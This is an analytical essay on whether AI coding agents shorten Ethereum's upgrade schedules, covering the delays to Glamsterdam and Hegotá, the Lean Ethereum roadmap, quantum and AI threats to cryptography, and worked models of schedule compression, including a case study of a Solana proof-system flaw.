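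*Enshrined proposer-builder separation* (ePBS), Glamsterdam's hardest piece of engineering, caused its first delay. Currently, the operator chosen to propose a block can get the block's contents from a specialised builder through software outside the protocol. ePBS brings this exchange into Ethereum's rules, so every client must handle cases where one party fails or the two disagree. By January, developers had moved FOCIL, a feature that makes it harder to censor transactions, out of Glamsterdam to reduce its scope, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2026). In an April post, the Foundation nevertheless described ePBS as "trickier than anticipated", and a commentary in the same post called a second-quarter launch unlikely.

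This delay is partly at odds with the argument about fixed stages, because coding agents should speed up implementation more than any other part of the schedule. But the clients also have to behave identically in rare failures. If one team finishes in a week, the shared tests still can't start until the other teams finish.

In late April, just over 100 contributors spent a week in Svalbard working on the upgrade. By Friday they had stable versions of ePBS running with external builders, according to *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026). The meeting produced the clearest progress of the spring. *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026) also listed EIP-8037, which changes the price of adding data to Ethereum's state, as finalised.

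Kim, who covers the developers' calls, later reported that they had accepted a new proposal, EIP-8282, as technically necessary even though it could significantly delay the upgrade. In June The Defiant, a news site, noted that past forks had spent two to four months on public test networks, which would put Glamsterdam on mainnet between September and December.

Daodu (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6* that by September developers had missed one date for the Sepolia fork and had four unresolved problems on their private test networks. Daodu suspected that the new date would slip too, but the fork took place on 6 October as planned. Sepolia then ran with a limit of 200 million gas per block, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Glamsterdam ensaya bloques de 200M y los mercados toman nota*. Gas is Ethereum's unit of computing work, and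 mainnet's limit in February was 60 million per block. However, Sepolia's blocks were only 26–46% full, so the test didn't put the network under full load.

The second slip had a different cause. On 22 October developers postponed the Hoodi fork planned for 26 October. The Ethereum Foundation explained in November that the security firm ChainSecurity had found a few projects that Glamsterdam would make vulnerable. The projects' code relied on assumptions that EIP-8037 and a related proposal, EIP-8038, would break by changing gas charges.

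An application may set aside a fixed amount of gas for storing a record. If the price rises above that amount, the step fails, and the rest of the application may not handle the failure. A client team can't fix this by correcting its own code, because the client already applies the new prices as specified.

Developers eventually decided to proceed without changing the protocol and moved the Hoodi fork to 15 December. Writing client code faster would not have avoided this 50-day delay, because none of Glamsterdam's rules changed. Faster checking might have avoided it, since developers had called EIP-8037 finalised more than five months before they postponed the fork, and AI agents could have spent that time searching existing applications for the broken assumptions.

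If operators get a month's notice, as they did before Fusaka, Glamsterdam will reach mainnet in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. That would be more than 13 months after Fusaka, compared with the seven months or less that the Foundation planned in February. Measured from Fusaka, the schedule compression would be about 0.5, meaning that the upgrade would have taken about twice as long as planned.

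Hegotá has slipped further. Under the February plan, Hegotá was to be running on mainnet in late 2026. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), published in September, client teams could realistically start implementing it in late 2026. One reason is that its date depended heavily on Glamsterdam, as the Foundation had warned in April.

Hegotá's scope had also grown. In April it had one major feature, FOCIL, and the Foundation's commentary suggested that having only one might let it follow Glamsterdam quickly. By September developers had added a second, Frame Transactions, which lets users choose how their accounts authorise payments. Developers must also test how the two features interact, and they had 62 proposals to consider for the upgrade. However, the Foundation reported in November that work on Hegotá was continuing at full strength during Glamsterdam's delay, so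 the two schedules now overlap.

### The three-to-four-year rebuild

Buterin set out the longer schedule on 4 July, after a meeting of researchers in Berlin. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines 'Lean Ethereum' Roadmap, a Three-to-Four-Year Protocol Overhaul* reports that the plan would replace "almost every major piece of the protocol". Computers would check a short STARK proof instead of re-executing every transaction. New cryptography would resist quantum computers, and blocks would become final after only one or two rounds of voting. Ethereum would also get a new kind of state that could grow much larger than today's.

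The plan's finishing date hardly moved in the months after Buterin's prediction. The February strawmap already ended in 2029, and three to four years from July 2026 is between mid-2029 and mid-2030. According to Four Pillars, a research firm, the revised strawmap has six forks instead of seven and moves full quantum resistance one fork earlier. Buterin attributed the quantum resistance move to quantum safety becoming much more urgent, rather than to faster coding.

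The researcher Dankrad Feist thought the timetable "very slow" and argued that language models made it realistic to finish in about a year. As a rough check, if the five forks after Glamsterdam went one after another and each spent as long on public test networks as Fusaka did, testing and rollout alone would take 315 days. Finishing in a year would therefore require putting more changes into each fork, overlapping the tests or shortening them.

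Matt Liston, replying to Feist, considered two years "between possible and likely" but thought it would be irresponsible for Buterin or the Foundation to promise a timeline of one or two years. The analyst Ignas recalled that the Merge, Ethereum's major upgrade of 2022, had been described as "six months away" for about four years. Some of the caution in the official timetable may therefore come from embarrassment over past delays, as well as from the amount of work.

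In September the Foundation set a firmer target of making every layer of Ethereum quantum-resistant by December 2029. It chose that date to be ready in case a quantum computer could break today's cryptography as early as 2030, an assumption it calls deliberately aggressive. The required pace depends on how much of the plan must be finished by then.

| Milestone by December 2029 | Forks after Glamsterdam | Average interval if Glamsterdam had launched in December 2026 |
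|---|---|---|
| Basic protection, with reduced guarantees | 3 | 12 months |
| Full quantum resistance, if developers reorder two forks | 4 | 9 months |
| Full quantum resistance in the current order | 5 | 7.2 months |

A launch in January 2027 would cut the last figure to about seven months. Fusaka followed the Pectra upgrade by about seven months in 2025, but developers would now have to keep up that pace for five forks. The Foundation writes that it can't meet the deadline by shipping forks one after another, so teams will have to implement one while they specify the next and research those after it. The Foundation also expects to need more people, including cryptographers, security reviewers and testers, than for any earlier series of forks.

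### Why consensus cryptography has to wait

The Foundation wants to introduce new cryptography differently for users and for validators, the operators who propose blocks and vote on them. Frame Transactions will let users switch their accounts to another signature scheme without a new fork for each scheme, for example if researchers find a weakness in the one they use.

Validators don't have that flexibility. Ethereum combines their votes, so they all need the same signature scheme and aggregation method, which can change only through a fork. If somebody broke the scheme after it went live, operators would have to coordinate another switch while an attacker might be able to forge votes. The Foundation therefore wants this cryptography "battle-tested and hardened before rollout". It also plans to wait for the complete post-quantum design of the consensus layer instead of releasing parts separately.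 The Foundation's post-quantum team says the preferred replacement for today's signatures is hash-based, and it expects the whole transition to take years.

AI has made this caution more important. In a post of 23 November, Kev Wedderburn, one of the Foundation's protocol coordinators, called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computers because models are starting to improve on decades-old algorithms. Wedderburn expects similar advances in the mathematics behind cryptography and wants Ethereum to rely on the most conservative assumptions. The next day, the Ethereum Foundation announced on its *Research & Development* page the choice of a single hash function, Keccak-256, for the new design. Justin Drake warned that AI could expose weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, 2026).

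On 6 December Drake and Antonio Sanso warned that people should treat BN254, an elliptic curve used by several privacy and proof systems, as insecure even against ordinary computers. Ethereum's base protocol was not at risk, but they advised users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their funds in the coming weeks.

EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) describes a November proposal to reorganise Ethereum's development around defences against quantum and AI threats. AI could therefore help developers build new cryptography sooner, but it could also increase the amount of existing cryptography they have to replace.

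### What nine months of dates can show

Jiayao Qi built a prototype of Ethereum's roadmap within about two weeks, but established teams have not yet put the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, on mainnet. This is evidence against the idea that making code easier to produce would quickly bring Ethereum's upgrades forward. AI may still have sped those teams up, since Glamsterdam might have taken even longer without it.

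Two public comments from the Foundation don't settle this, because neither includes a measurement of how client teams' pace or reviewing has changed. In *An update from Tomasz*, its departing co-director Stańczak (2026) wrote in February that the Foundation was automating more of its work by using AI for coordination, and that developers were well placed to keep shipping "on time". Wedderburn wrote in November that models were finding bugs in production software, such as the Linux kernel, "faster than people can review them", which suggests a growing review load.

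There is also no similar upgrade that developers built without AI over the same period. Fusaka is a poor substitute because it didn't include anything like ePBS. Three new coordinators took over the Ethereum Foundation's protocol work in May, and in June the Foundation cut its annual budget by about 40% and eliminated 54 roles, a fifth of its staff. Either change could have slowed the work, whatever AI contributed.

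A roadmap can change faster than developers finish it. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin's Ethereum Roadmap Prioritizes Quantum Readiness and Privacy* notes that Buterin's plan has replaced Verkle trees and state expiry, two major designs in the 2023 version, with other constructions. A team that had used coding agents to finish both in 2023 would have completed, ahead of schedule, two features that are no longer planned.

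Hegotá should be a better test of AI's effect, because capable coding agents will have been available throughout its implementation. If Glamsterdam launches in January, Hegotá would have to reach mainnet around August 2027 to keep to the seven-month pace.

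## A worked estimate for a four-year cryptographic project

Suppose a team plans a new cryptographic protocol for a shared network and expects it to take 48 months without AI. The stages run one after another, and all the durations are assumptions. AI can speed up the first five stages, which consist of labour and take 38 months, but not the remaining ten months of agreement and rollout.

| Stage | Without AI | Only implementation 3× faster | Research to implementation 3× faster | Audit 3× faster as well | All labour takes no time |
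|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Specification | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Security proof | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Implementation | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Audit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Agreement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rollout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total months** | 48 | 41.3 | 28 | 22.7 | 10 |
| **Schedule compression** | 1 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 2.12 | 4.8 |

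Tripling the speed of implementation saves less than seven months. Extending the same speedup to research, specification and proof saves another 13. To finish in 16 months, a third of the original schedule, the team would have to do all 38 months of labour in six, which means working 6.3 times as fast on everything from research to audit.

### Testing the assumed durations

Making a whole stage three times faster is harder than making its main task three times faster, because AI has to speed up more than two thirds of the stage's work. *Academia x Industry* (2026) uses a 2019 study of 5,928 developers at Microsoft, who spent around 44% of their time on work that AI can now assist, such as coding, fixing bugs, testing and code review. Even if AI made all of that ten times faster, the developers would work only 1.66 times faster overall. At that rate, implementation would take six months instead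 of 3.3, and the whole project would take 44 months instead of 41.3.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024. They typically spent about 11% of the week coding, 9% debugging and 12% on communication and meetings. Only 8% of those invited responded, and the survey took place during a company-wide push on security. Working hours are also a rough guide to a schedule, since some of those meetings concern other projects and an agent can keep working during them. A threefold speedup of implementation is therefore possible, but optimistic for a team whose week otherwise stays the same.

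The assumed audit looks too long. The security firm Trail of Bits' *Cryptography* page lists 59 public reviews that took a total of 334 person-weeks. The average was 5.7 person-weeks, which two people could do in about three weeks. Larger systems take more work. Veridise's *Find out why Risc Zero chose us for crypto security* (2025) describes six analysts spending 16 weeks on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and Veridise's *Manta Circuits audit report* (2023) describes five engineers spending seven weeks on a library of circuits.

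Eight months is about 35 weeks, more than twice the longest of these. An audit stage could last that long if it included the wait for an auditor, the repairs and a second audit, but AI would then shorten it less. If four of the eight months are waiting, a threefold speedup of the rest leaves an audit stage of 5.3 months and a project of 25.3 months, not 22.7. If the whole stage takes only four months, the project takes 44 months without AI and 21.3 with it, a compression of 2.06.

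### Tools that improve during the project

The table assumes that the tools on the last day are no better than those on the first. Suppose instead that AI makes labour *s* times faster at the start and that this speed doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the team works at a speed of *s* × 2^(*t*/*d*), measured in months of unaided work per month. Adding up the work done between the start and month *T* (an integral) gives

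(*s* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The labour is finished when this equals *W*, the months it would have taken without AI. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = *d* × log₂(1 + *W* × ln 2 / (*s* × *d*))

With *W* = 38, *d* = 12 and tools that give no speedup at first (*s* = 1), the labour takes 20.1 months. The ten fixed months bring the total to 30.1 months, a compression of 1.59. If the tools triple the speed of work from the start (*s* = 3), the labour takes 9.5 months and the whole project takes 19.5, a compression of 2.46.

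| Total months if the speed doubles every | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed 1 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 48 |
| Starting speed 3 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 22.7 |

The doubling time matters a lot if the tools start out useless and much less if they are already good. At a starting speed of 3, most of the labour is over before the tools have improved much. The formula also assumes that the fixed months come last. A wait in the middle would add less to the schedule, because the team would do the later work with better tools.

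In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked a similar question about when to start a long calculation if computers double in speed every 18 months. They assumed that an astronomer buys one computer and keeps it, so waiting to buy a faster one gives an earlier finish for any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine. With 38 months of work and a 12-month doubling time, the best plan under their rule is to wait 13.6 months and then work for 17.3, finishing after 30.9. An engineering team can switch to each new AI model as it comes out, so it finishes the same work in 20.1 months and gains nothing by waiting.

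AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* is closer to the calculation here. For each step in AI research, it estimates how long people would need without AI, then simulates the step with a speedup that grows along the way.

### Where the speed and the doubling time come from

The threefold speed and the 12-month doubling time were not measured on cryptographic work. The threefold figure is the median speedup that workers reported to METR (2026), whose trials found much smaller speedups. The formula also requires the speed at which work gets done in sequence. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, and points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. An engineer who runs ten agents at once may produce far more code without finishing a difficult proof much sooner.

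The 12-month doubling time is only a round number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published one forecaster's median estimates for coding at AI companies, which were a current speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Only the part of the speedup above 1 doubles, so a speedup of 2 becomes 3 after five months and 5 after ten.

The five-month estimate rests partly on two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gave a speedup of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. Taken at face value, these figures imply a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier survey covered only some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one involved a model that was unusually strong for its date. The forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, allowed for the strong model and partly deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower. METR's respondents expected a slower pace still. They estimated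 how many times more valuable AI makes their work, and the part of that multiple above 1 doubled about every seven months between March 2025 and March 2026. Their forecast for March 2027 implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

If Kokotajlo's inputs applied to all 38 months of labour, the project would take 21.2 months, but the inputs are estimates for coding. Implementation starts after 20 months, by which time coding would be 17 times faster. If AI sped up only that stage, the stage would take about 17 days and the project would still take 38.6 months.

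### What changes the answer most

If the tools stay the same throughout the project, the total is the fixed months plus the labour months divided by the speed. At a speed of 3, moving a month of work from labour to the fixed stages adds two thirds of a month to the schedule. If 20 of the 48 months were fixed instead of ten, the total would rise from 22.7 to 29.3 months.

Faster tools also make the fixed stages more important. At 3.8 times the original speed, the labour takes ten months, as long as agreement and rollout together. Halving the fixed stages saves more time than doubling the speed again only when the work is already going faster than that.

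People disagree about whether AI can speed up some stages, and the audit is the longest of these. If everything before the audit goes three times faster, the project takes 28 months if the audit still takes eight, and 22.7 months if AI speeds it up by the same factor. This 5.3-month difference is larger than the effect of any doubling time in the table for a team that starts at a speed of 3.

#### A flaw found late

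A flaw that forces the team to redo half of the specification, proof, implementation and audit would add 14 months of labour without AI, or 4.7 months if AI tripled the speed. If the flaw turns up after the operators have agreed to the design, they have to agree again, and if it turns up after rollout, they have to repeat the rollout too.

| When the team finds the flaw | Total without AI | Total with labour 3× faster | Compression |
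|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 48 | 22.7 | 2.12 |
| End of the audit | 62 | 27.3 | 2.27 |
| After agreement | 68 | 33.3 | 2.04 |
| After rollout | 72 | 37.3 | 1.93 |

The last column assumes that the flaw appears at the same point with or without AI, which may be wrong in either direction. If the team misses a flaw because nobody read the generated code closely, and a slower team would have avoided it, the fair comparison might be 48 months without AI against 33.3 with it, a compression of only 1.44. If AI finds a flaw during the audit that people would have found only after rollout, the comparison is 72 months against 27.3, a compression of 2.63. Finding flaws earlier can therefore save more time than writing code faster.

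A flaw in Solana, a public blockchain, shows how long a repair can take. Solana's *confidential transfers* hide the amounts that people send and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the sums are right. In such a proof, the prover should have to answer a challenge that nobody could predict. Solana's software used a standard method, the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which computes the challenge by hashing the values in the proof. But the software left out one value, so a dishonest prover could work out the challenge first and choose that value afterwards. According to zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program*, an attacker could have created or destroyed tokens at will.

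The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) records that a researcher reported the flaw on 10 June 2025 and developers switched off confidential transfers the next day. Because it was the second flaw reported in that program, they decided on more audits before switching the feature back on, and expected the process to take "at least a few months".

At least four reviews followed. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) covers a public audit from 21 August to 23 September, which found nothing of high or medium severity. Starting in mid-September, two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed the code for four weeks and found no serious vulnerabilities. Least Authority's *Token-2022 Confidential Transfer* (2025) came in November, and Trail of Bits lists a review of seven person-weeks for January 2026. Solana Compass reports that the feature returned on 17 June 2026, just over a year after the shutdown.

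Adding one value to a hash can't have taken much of that year, so faster coding would have saved little. The case doesn't show how quickly developers could have moved in an emergency, because hardly anyone used the feature and there was little reason to hurry. But a pause of that length would lengthen a 22.7-month schedule by more than half.

#### Stages that overlap

The table also treats the stages as strictly sequential, which, as Wang notes, real workflows are not.

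If the team writes the proof during implementation and the operators reach agreement during the audit, the project would take 37 months instead of 48, even without AI. This compression of 1.30 is more than the team would get by tripling the speed of implementation alone. Overlapping the stages increases the risk of rework, however, since the operators may agree to a design that the audit then changes.

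If AI also makes all labour three times faster, the total drops to 18.3 months. The project then finishes 2.62 times faster than originally planned, but AI accounts for only a factor of 2.02 and the overlap for the rest.

The overlap also means that some speedups don't shorten the schedule. Agreement takes six months, so cutting the audit below six months saves no time, and a 1.33-fold speedup of the audit shortens the schedule as much as a threefold one. Faster proof-writing helps only if the proof would otherwise take longer than the code.

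### What each view would put in

Someone who expects schedules to shrink severalfold would count all 38 months as labour and assume fast, improving tools. Someone who expects fixed stages to dominate would add to the ten fixed months, perhaps by counting the whole audit as fixed, along with half of the research stage, as time for outsiders to attack the design. This makes 23 fixed months and 25 of labour. Someone who thinks the speedup is unknown would keep the stages as they are and try a range of speedups, such as METR's, from 1.04 in a trial to 3 in the survey.

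| View | Labour and fixed months | Speed of labour | Total months | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severalfold | 38 and 10 | 3, doubling every year | 19.5 | 2.46 |
| Severalfold, boldest speed | 38 and 10 | 12 | 13.2 | 3.65 |
| Fixed stages | 25 and 23 | 3 | 31.3 | 1.53 |
| Unknown speedup | 38 and 10 | 1.04 to 3 | 46.5 to 22.7 | 1.03 to 2.12 |

Anthropic's staff informally reported the speed of 12 for their own work. Lifland and colleagues, who extrapolate from such reports, warn that the reports may be too optimistic, and nobody has reported a similar figure for a cryptographic project. Without the speed of 12, even the severalfold view's other inputs give a compression of about 2.5.

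Splitting AI's gains equally between speed and security, as Buterin advises, raises the required speedup further. With ten months fixed, cutting the whole project to a third of its length would then require a speedup of about 40, compared with nine if no stage were fixed.

The fixed-stages estimate depends much less on how good the tools become. At a speed of 12, it is still 25.1 months, only about six fewer than at a speed of 3. Counting its 13 extra fixed months as labour instead would cut that 25.1-month figure by almost 12 months.
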